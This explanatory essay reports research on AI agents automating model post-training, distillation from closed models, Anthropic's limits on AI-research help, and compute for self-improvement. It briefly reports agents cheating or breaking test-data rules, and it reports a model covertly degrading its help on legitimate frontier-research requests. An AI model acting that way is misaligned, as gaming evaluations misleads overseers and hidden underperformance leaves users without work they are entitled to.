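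Yu and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 train Qwen3-4B with parts of the harness removed. The full harness scored 32.6, and a plain command line scored 26.7. Removing the training rules lowered the score to 20.2, and removing the record-keeping lowered it to 24.1, both below the plain command line. This may be because an agent with only some of the rules leaves its files where the next step can't find them.

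*TrainExplorer* has the highest score in its own comparison. It uses GLM-5.2 in four roles. A planner reads from a library of over 300 research papers and lists the methods that could suit the task. A second agent proposes an experiment, a third writes and runs it, and a fourth compares the result with an earlier run. Each experiment changes only one component, such as the data or the training method, so the agents can tell what caused a gain or a loss.

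GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 in this system and 31.7 in plain Claude Code. The harness added 7.3 points, more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.5-point lead over GLM-5.2 when both use ordinary harnesses, so the open-weight model with a better harness outscored the stronger closed model. This doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is the better trainer, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not run in the same system.

The 39.0 figure may also be a little high. The system keeps whichever model scored best on the target test during the search, then measures it three more times. The extra measurements reduce the effect of lucky answers, but they can't correct for choosing a model that happens to suit the 30 questions of AIME 2025.

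Anyone who has downloaded a model can easily copy a harness too. Yu and colleagues have published theirs, and it costs almost nothing to run. But part of its benefit comes from human expertise. Its rules are based on what experienced engineers had learned about training, and *TrainExplorer*'s planner chooses among methods from the scientific literature. Everybody can get these gains, but only once, and they don't mean that the agent could have worked out the rules itself.

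### Teaching an open-weight model to train others

Yu and colleagues also tried a smaller open-weight agent, with 35 billion parameters, and found that it did the job poorly. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then asked whether a model of that size could learn to do it. They started by collecting practice tasks. Their software searched three years of papers from seven conferences, and a public evaluation platform, for datasets that could serve as a training target. It found 547 candidates and got 315 running. The researchers removed tasks with unreliable scoring. They also removed tasks on which GPT-5-mini did not beat the untrained Qwen3-4B by at least 10 points, because such tasks give little sign of whether training has worked. This left 281 tasks in ten fields.

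Stronger models then worked on these tasks for up to five hours at a time, with written guidance about common mistakes. One frequent mistake was failing to give a model a proper signal for ending its answers, so that it kept writing. Gao and colleagues discarded sessions that contained such mistakes, sessions with cheating, and sessions whose final model had not measurably improved. They split the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training examples and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on them.

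The 35-billion-parameter model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95 after fine-tuning. In the same harness, GLM-5.2, a model about twenty times as large, scored 29.52, GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36. Much of the gain came from completing a training run at all. Before fine-tuning, the model completed at least one run in 15 of the 28 combinations and improved the target model in 11. Afterwards, it completed at least one in all 28 and improved the target model in 26.

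The agent improved most when it was trained on sessions that passed both filters. On a shorter version of the benchmark, which has its own scale, it scored 5.8 before training. It scored 30.7 after training on sessions without the listed mistakes, 26.1 after training on sessions that produced improved models, and 53.3 after training on sessions that met both conditions. A session can produce an improved model despite containing mistakes, and an agent trained to copy that session learns the mistakes too.

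The comparison with GPT-5.5 is uneven because Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the maximum. They also downloaded in advance the datasets that other agents had used in published runs, so every agent had less searching to do. The practice tasks have the same form as PostTrainBench. The model learned this one kind of research job well, but nobody has tested it on others.

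Its weakest subjects were competition mathematics and creative writing. It could learn only what its teachers, the stronger models, had already done successfully. The practice set contained many hard mathematics problems, but the teachers rarely improved a target model on them, so the filter removed nearly all of those sessions. On creative writing, big gains usually came from letting the small model learn from a larger one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in ten of its 28 runs, but the sessions that the 35-billion-parameter model learned from included no examples of this.

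Gao and colleagues write that they "do not close the loop", because they never used their trained model to train an improved successor. It trained models of at most four billion parameters, and it had itself learned from stronger models. The 281 tasks are scored automatically, so the trained model could attempt them and learn from its own successful sessions, as in STaR. This would probably make it succeed more often, but it is much less certain that it would produce any successes on the hard mathematics tasks, where even the teachers had almost none.

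### Athanor: a general model in 104 hours

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested part of Lambert's doubt about balancing many goals. They wanted one model that did well at mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, following instructions and tasks that require many actions. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked on it for 104 hours, each with an eight-chip computer, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents could use public datasets and their own models' outputs but could not call a stronger model. Their one-sentence instruction was to get the highest possible score on six development tests.

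The researchers kept a second set of six tests secret. Each covered the same ability as one of the development tests but used different material, such as mathematics contests held later. This guards against a long search finding a model that does well only on the known questions.

On the development tests, the agents raised the average from 15.9 to 67.3, and Alibaba's own instruct version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scores 66.5. The scores on the secret tests were:

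| Ability | Base model | Agents' model | Alibaba's instruct version | Alibaba's reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Code | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

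The agents' model and the instruct version are effectively tied, since the 0.3-point difference between them is well within the margin of error. Without multi-step action, for which the agents used recorded expert solutions as training data, the instruct version would be about one point ahead. The reasoning version is nearly 15 points ahead of the agents' model and may be the better comparison, because both write out their reasoning before they answer.

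The whole campaign cost about $11,800, of which $1,074 paid for the agents' own model calls and the rest for renting chips. The score on the development tests reached 50 after $1,100 of spending and 60 after $2,400. The last six points cost about $8,000, which fits Lambert's experience that the last few points are the hardest.

The agents used four known methods in sequence. They fine-tuned the base model on worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of several models, and finally trained on the averaged model's shortest correct answers. The researchers had supplied code for the first three. Running that code unchanged closed 30% of the gap to the instruct version on the secret tests.

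The most impressive work came from one agent on the first day. Its fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself. The agent examined the answers that had hit the length limit and found that 331 of the 351 on coding problems were such loops. Reinforcement learning did not help, and the agent worked out why. The tests mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and this caused the loops. In training, the model picked its words with some randomness, so it rarely looped and there was nothing to penalize. The agent rewrote the training program to make a quarter of the attempts greedy. In a small check, loops fell from 86 to 18, and the model's development score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Within hours, the other three agents had copied the change.

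The agents had human help, however. Zhou and colleagues had read the records of earlier campaigns and removed whatever slowed the agents down, such as confusing commands. They also intervened once, when they told the agents for the first time that the result would count as a team's. The agents had shared no models for almost 16 hours, but one fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds after being told. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined the training of several agents.

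The campaign also relied on stronger models. The agents are closed models far more capable than the one they trained, and Zhou and colleagues did not try the experiment with open-weight agents. The largest dataset the agents used was a public collection of reasoning distilled from a stronger model, so the ban on outside teachers applied only during the campaign. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign on one base model, which isn't enough to estimate how often another team of agents would do as well.

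The agents spent only about 9% of the time working and 87% waiting for training runs and evaluations, so even infinitely fast agents would have shortened the campaign by less than a tenth. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since faster thinking does not shorten the experiments. Better judgement could still save time by making some of the 500 jobs unnecessary.

### What the agents lack

An agent can fail because it carries out a plan badly or because it sticks to a bad plan. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the abilities needed to avoid each failure. Execution-level ability covers fixing bugs, formatting data and adjusting settings. Strategy-level ability means changing the plan itself, by switching the training method, the source of data or the order of stages, when the results suggest that the current plan won't bring further improvement.

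They divide an agent's shortfall accordingly. Let $V^*$ be the best score that any strategy could reach, $V^*(s_1)$ the best that the agent's first strategy could reach, and $V$ the agent's actual score. If the agent never changes strategy, then

$$V^* - V = \big(V^* - V^*(s_1)\big) + \big(V^*(s_1) - V\big).$$

Suppose fine-tuning on examples could raise a model's score to 65 at best, adding reinforcement learning could raise it to 80, and an agent that only fine-tunes the model gets 60. Perfect fine-tuning would add 5 points, but the agent would have to try a different method to gain the other 15.

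Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 recorded runs from PostTrainBench. In 3,557 cases an agent trained a model and then trained again, but it changed strategy in between in only 74 of them (2.1%). The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Across models and tests, Claude Code usually began by updating all the weights, while Codex usually began by training a small add-on such as a low-rank adapter.

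They then tried to get Claude Opus 4.6 out of this habit. First they gave it a research journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed each model. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap to the vendor's version on three tests, compared with 49% on its own. But it followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one case it wrote a program for reinforcement learning and never ran it. When it had extra computing time for reasoning, it kept polishing the same approach.

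Human advice helped when it came partway through a run and named a specific alternative. When a person corrected the plan before training began, the agent carried out the new plan competently but then stuck to that plan instead of its own. When the researchers went back to the middle of a finished run and told the agent to switch to a particular alternative, it scored higher on all three tests than it had without help, by as much as 17.4 points. When they only asked it to reconsider, it chose every time to carry on as before.

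This is good evidence of a habit but not of a permanent limit. The researchers chose the moment and the alternative knowing how the original run had ended, and they ran each test once, on one small model. They also used an older agent, because newer ones either gave very uneven results or broke the rules about test data. The later *TrainExplorer* shows that software can supply much of what was missing. Its agents changed the training method or data source between 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% for plain Claude Code with the same model. In trials on Qwen3-1.7B, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planner, and to 34.2 if agents could change several things at once.

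Opus 5.5 also moved through four training stages in Athanor without anyone telling it to, but its choice of data was narrow. Within an hour, all four agents had picked the same collection of reasoning examples, which made up between 76% and 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. They looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and never ran a controlled comparison between any two. One agent noticed the problem on the second day and started again from other data, but gave up after one round of experiments because the new model scored only about 55, compared with about 62 for the team's best. A new approach will nearly always look worse at first than one that has been refined for a day and a half. The team's behavior fits Salvaggio's point that copies of a model converge on the same ideas, although a team of different models might behave differently.

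The agents also seldom checked whether the answers in their data were correct. They did read samples, throw out solutions that were too long, and remove 1,093 examples that the scoring program could not mark. One agent remarked that some of the supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned a filter for them, but never ran it. In a single campaign this probably lowers the score by a few points, but in a loop where each model's outputs become training data for the next, unchecked errors could build up, as they do with majority voting in R-Zero.

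### From four billion parameters to the frontier

Much of what the agents can do should also be useful to a team training a much larger model. The agents use the same methods as large developers, and diagnosing a crashed job is a similar task at any size. During Athanor's campaign, the cloud provider took back three of the four computers, and the agents resumed on new ones, losing only 23 chip-hours of work.

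Gains from training a raw base model may be larger than those possible on a frontier model, because a raw base model has more easy improvements left to make. Gao and colleagues found that early gains usually came from correcting the output format and teaching the model when to stop, which the developers of a frontier model did long ago. Small models can also learn from public collections of stronger models' reasoning, but a model near the frontier has few stronger models to learn from, and most of those are closed.

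Experiments on large models also cost far more, so agents would get fewer of them. Athanor's agents ran 500 jobs and fully evaluated 174 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 700 times as many parameters as the model they trained. Although models of that kind use only some of their parameters for each word, nobody could try hundreds of variants of Kimi K3.1 Pro for a few thousand dollars. When a team can afford ten attempts instead of hundreds, choosing the right ones matters much more, and agents are weakest at such strategy-level choices. Agents could search for a recipe on small models and apply it once to a large one, as human researchers often do, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their agents' recipe would work on a larger model. *TrainExplorer* likewise leaves larger models and training across many computers to later work.

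Zhou and colleagues mention a somewhat larger trial, RSI Arena, a contest in which ten agents each post-train the same 30-billion-parameter model and people judge the results by preference. Human preference is a better proxy for usefulness than an average of six tests, and it is harder to optimise automatically because the agent can't ask a crowd of people after every run.

A closed loop would also need the trained model to become the trainer. The model that Athanor's agents produced is very unlikely to be able to do this. When Gao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a model more than twice its size, as an agent on PostTrainBench, it scored 7.7, compared with 7.5 for an agent that does nothing. After they trained it for this task, it scored 16.5.

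## How much open-weight models depend on closed ones

Gao and colleagues' agent and the small model in Athanor both learned from stronger models. If large open-weight models also stay near the frontier mainly by learning from closed models, the argument goes, they can come close to those models but cannot pass them. Open-weight developers would then never lead the frontier, and a self-improvement process that used only open-weight models would soon have no stronger model to learn from.

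### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers, which its terms of service forbid. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token figures below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Lambert uses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

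| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 | reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic is highly confident about who was behind the accounts, and says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It offers much less support for its claim that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, because it doesn't measure how much any model improved as a result. The claim also helps Anthropic answer people who cite those advances as proof that export controls on chips have failed.

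OpenAI had made a similar accusation after DeepSeek released R1, alleging that DeepSeek had obtained the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide from users. This reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows the student model how to reach an answer.

Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a company uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Lambert says that training on data from any model you don't own is arguably distillation, which would include his own work on Olmo 3, a fully open American model. Whether the Chinese developers broke the rules matters legally but has little bearing on how much their models gained.

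### How much the copying is worth

Lambert thinks the 150 to 400 billion tokens he attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax together could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples totalled 20 billion tokens. He expects DeepSeek's much smaller volume to have had a negligible effect on its next model. He may be underestimating the effect, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. But DeepSeek's exchanges also included grading and politically sensitive questions, so it probably collected much less reasoning data than the table suggests.

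The number of tokens is a crude measure. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher model's outputs has often made the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, which suggests that a single benchmark can be badly misleading. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

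A saving of that size could be worth a great deal of time. If distillation multiplies the effect of a developer's compute by $m$, and the frontier's effective compute (the amount of hardware times the efficiency of the methods) grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the developer gains about

$$12\,\frac{\ln m}{\ln g}\ \text{months}.$$

If $g$ were 10, a twofold saving would be worth 3.6 months, a threefold saving 5.7 and a fivefold saving 8.4. If $g$ were only 4, a threefold saving would be worth 9.5 months. These values are invented, but they show that losing a several-fold saving could double the lag, and that small changes in the assumptions change the result by months.

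Nobody has a sound estimate of how much distillation shortens open-weight models' lag behind closed ones. The obvious experiment, training a leading model with and without closed models' outputs, would be extremely expensive. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a developer has distilled a model. A high score would be a sign of copying, but it would not show how good the model would have been without it.

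In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that distillation helps most at the start of post-training, particularly when a developer moves into a new field. If closed models are far ahead in theoretical physics, for example, their solutions can give another model its first workable examples. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to make its own attempts rather than use a stronger model's. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the initial examples contribute less to the final result.

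Lambert adds that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been a likely teacher for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. MiniMax's behaviour doesn't fit the second point very well. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Switching may have taken almost no effort, so this is weak evidence of how much MiniMax gained, but the company evidently thought a newer teacher was worth trying.

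### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

R1's students all did worse than R1. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and its student with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model could match the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size. But a leading open-weight developer trains a very large student, whose size need not limit it in the same way.

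Even a student model that only imitates its teacher can outperform it if the developer filters the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher solves a difficult problem in 30% of its attempts, and the developer keeps only the attempts that pass a test. The student then trains only on correct solutions and may learn to solve such problems more than 30% of the time. It can also learn coding from one teacher and mathematics from another, and end up better overall than either.

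Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher model. A program that checks code or a numerical answer rewards any correct solution, including one that no teacher has ever produced. If the teacher does the grading, it limits the student again, because the student learns to give answers the teacher rates highly, even where the teacher is wrong. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, though Lambert thinks the few samples involved were probably for a small experiment or for starting off an internal model.

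There is little direct evidence of a student overtaking its teacher at the frontier. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet (he thinks version 3.5), which was at one point better than the larger Opus. He attributes much of that to training Sonnet on the outputs of internal versions of Opus. Anthropic could use its own unreleased models as teachers and had all its other methods and data, so the example shows only that having a teacher doesn't by itself prevent a student from passing it. Lambert still thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the American frontier this way.

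The claim that copying limits how capable open-weight models can become is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Training with a reliable checker can in principle take a downloaded model beyond every model it has learned from. In practice, the model still has to solve the hardest problems a first time, and a closed model's solutions help most with that.

### If the closed models became unavailable

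*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)* argues that losing access to closed models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers, although it calls data from those models a fantastic way to begin reasoning training. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies. Large technology firms have other data, such as ByteDance's video and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices.

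Open-weight models can also replace closed ones as a source of training data. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, Claude would have indirectly influenced Inkling. Cutting off access to Claude now would not undo what open-weight models have already learned.

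The loss would matter most just after a closed developer had made a breakthrough, because no open-weight teacher would yet have the new ability. An open-weight developer with a good model could keep improving it, but might need longer to reproduce the next advance from a closed developer.

### Original methods and other ways to follow

A developer can't learn how to build a more efficient model just by collecting Claude's answers. DeepSeek invented the training method GRPO and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes two further changes that Moonshot made.

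The first, Kimi Delta Attention, keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as the model processes text, instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. An experimental model using it needed up to 75% less memory and produced text up to six times as fast with a million-token input. The second, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw more on some earlier layers than on others. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched an ordinary one with 20% less training compute. Moonshot published both methods with code.

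Moonshot also claims that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Attention Residuals would account for a factor of only 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). The company credits the rest to Kimi Delta Attention, to a design that uses a smaller share of the model for each token, and to better training and data recipes. It had not disclosed its training data when it unveiled the model, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from another model's outputs.

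This work shows that open-weight developers can do original research, but it is weaker evidence that they could take the lead. Epoch AI points out that many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which can run far more experiments. Closed developers can also adopt anything Moonshot publishes, so its published methods don't give it a lasting advantage.

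Knowledge reaches followers in several other ways. Researchers talk to each other and change employers, though they move in both directions. Companies and universities publish papers. Developers can also train on public datasets of model outputs, such as OpenThoughts, without querying the model that generated them.

Knowing that something works is sometimes enough to help other developers reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Blocking distillation would not prevent this, because developers don't need access to the model they are trying to match.

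Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still be late. If it needed three months for a training run, Epoch AI notes, the leaders would gain three months while it trained. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they clearly still have to find out for themselves what works, despite what they learn from others. Since all these channels help a developer follow others, one that wants to lead has to do without them.

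### Anthropic's limits on help with AI research

Closed models can also help a competitor by doing some of its research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited this kind of help and did not tell users when the limits were applied. They covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or specialised chips. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

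Anthropic's reason, given in its *System Card* (2026), is that Claude could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack comparable safeguards. The small share of traffic is a poor measure of the effect on these developers, because very few organisations train frontier models, and one good answer about a training system that uses thousands of chips could save such an organisation more than a million ordinary answers would.

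The secrecy angered many people who might have accepted an open refusal. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reports that Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes the more practical problem that outside researchers can't easily measure or trust a model's abilities if those abilities might be secretly limited.

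Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic restricted others from using its best model for frontier research while using it for that purpose itself. He argued that a company that wanted to slow self-improvement would let everyone except itself use the model for that work. He claimed that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but another company could use the model to build a better one. He is right, though, that Anthropic's policy does nothing to slow Anthropic and could widen its lead.

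Anthropic apologised within a day or so and made the limits visible. Its apps now openly pass flagged requests to an Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time). In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said it had chosen hidden limits because it could target them more narrowly. Visible limits have to be more robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, and Anthropic warned that they might block more legitimate requests. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version, and the share may now be higher.

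Anthropic still applies the limits to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists similar checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But Athanor's agents ran on Opus 5.5, which suggests small-scale experiments are still possible.

It is hard to say whether such limits drive researchers to open-weight models. Lambert reported that the limits had "galvanized" his colleagues who build open models, but this is one builder's account of a small group that already preferred open weights, and it doesn't show how many other people switched. Researchers do have a good reason to switch if their flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 anyway. Kimi K3 did almost as well as Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, so they would lose very little on that kind of work. The difference could be greater on the large distributed systems that the limits cover, which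 PostTrainBench doesn't test. Someone who wants agents to run experiments for weeks may accept a somewhat weaker model, because no company can restrict a downloaded copy halfway through.

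## How much compute a self-improvement process needs

The owner of a downloaded model still needs chips to use it. There is no fixed amount of compute at which self-improvement becomes possible, because the process involves four activities with different compute needs: running the agents, fine-tuning an existing model, pretraining a successor, and running experiments to find better methods. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about twenty chips, and fully fine-tuning it takes several hundred. Pretraining costs tens of millions of dollars, and the experiments usually cost several times more. Economists disagree about how far a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

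### Running and fine-tuning a large model

If a computer stores each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights take up

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ terabytes}.$$

Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone fill 18 of them. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, but its actual file is a little larger and would fill 20. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server with eight of them can be enough. The text the model is working on also takes up some memory.

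Processing power is less of a problem. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimates that 50 billion parameters are active per token, under 2% of the total. At the usual two operations per active parameter, each token takes about 100 billion operations. Moonshot's service produced 62 tokens per second at launch and charged $15 per million. An agent writing continuously at that speed would produce 5.4 million tokens a day for about $80. A hundred such agents would cost $2.9 million a year, plus the cost of everything they read.

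Full fine-tuning takes far more memory. In a common setup, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which way to change it and by how much), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters therefore needs about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs about $27,000 a day.

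A low-rank adapter avoids most of this because the original weights stay fixed and need no gradients or averages. In the earlier example of a matrix with 25 million numbers, the adapter had 1.28% as many. If that ratio held throughout Kimi K3, the owner would train 36 billion parameters, which would take 0.57 terabytes. With the fixed weights stored in 4 bits, the total would be about 2 terabytes, or the memory of 25 chips instead of 560. Many people add adapters to only some of the matrices and need even less. Both totals leave out the intermediate results of the calculation, which take more memory as the training examples get longer. An adapter reduces processing much less than memory, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. It also restricts how much the training can change.

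To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}.$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job uses. An H800's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, and its assumed price is $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 20 billion tokens, the amount in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples, would therefore take $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, this would take 6,700 chip-hours and cost about $13,500. With 560 chips, it would finish in twelve hours.

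One round of fine-tuning is therefore cheap, even for one of the largest open-weight models, if someone can get several hundred connected chips for a day. Reinforcement learning costs more for the same number of operations because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the extra cost could be anything from modest to very large.

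### Pretraining a successor and finding better methods

By the same formula, pretraining a new model with 50 billion active parameters on, say, 30 trillion tokens would take $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is about 10 million chip-hours, which would cost about $20 million.

The 560 chips that were enough for fine-tuning would take just over two years. That is too long to be worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a rival who started later could finish first with a better model. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, and finishing in that time would take about 1,540 chips. Leading developers may also soon reach the nine-month limit, since their training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

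The $20 million pays only for the final run, the one that produces the finished model. Before it, a developer tries ideas at several sizes, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how three companies divided their spending on research compute, using disclosures that MiniMax and Z.ai made before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Everything else |
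|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

If a $20 million run made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of the whole programme's cost, the programme would cost between $90 million and $210 million, close to what Z.ai and MiniMax each spent in a year. The shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and Z.ai's excludes computers it owns. Both shares also measure spending rather than operations, and chips probably stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

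A follower may need fewer experiments because it can see what has worked for others, but Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's larger share of compute for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

Open-weight developers have much less compute than the leaders. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's and 35 times as much as MiniMax's over roughly the same period. Epoch AI doubts that learning from others can make up for even a tenfold difference. The leaders' budgets have also kept growing. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. It also says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure presumably includes the compute used to serve customers. The companies say little about how they divide their training between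 pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what they spend on running AI agents for research.

### Returns to research on fixed hardware

Better software might make up for some of this shortage. If a developer has fully automated its research but gets no new chips, its progress depends partly on whether its AI researchers multiply faster than improvements become harder to find.

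The returns parameter $r$ shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. To double efficiency once more, the total has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The same chips can meanwhile do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so, ignoring duplicated work, each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

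times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take this many months:

| $r$ | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.07 | 12 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Software progress accelerates whenever $r$ is above 1, but if $r$ is only just above 1, the acceleration is much slower than the explosion people fear. If $r$ were 1.07, the doubling time would halve only after about fifteen doublings, which would take eleven years. If $r$ were 2, the doubling time would halve after two doublings.

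Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 4 and concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists this alongside several other estimates. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 from computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Of these other estimates, only the one from language models has a range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

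All of these estimates may overstate how much research effort contributed to past AI progress, because researchers' supply of chips was growing fast at the time and some of the progress may have come from the extra compute. A self-improvement process on fixed hardware would not have that growth in compute.

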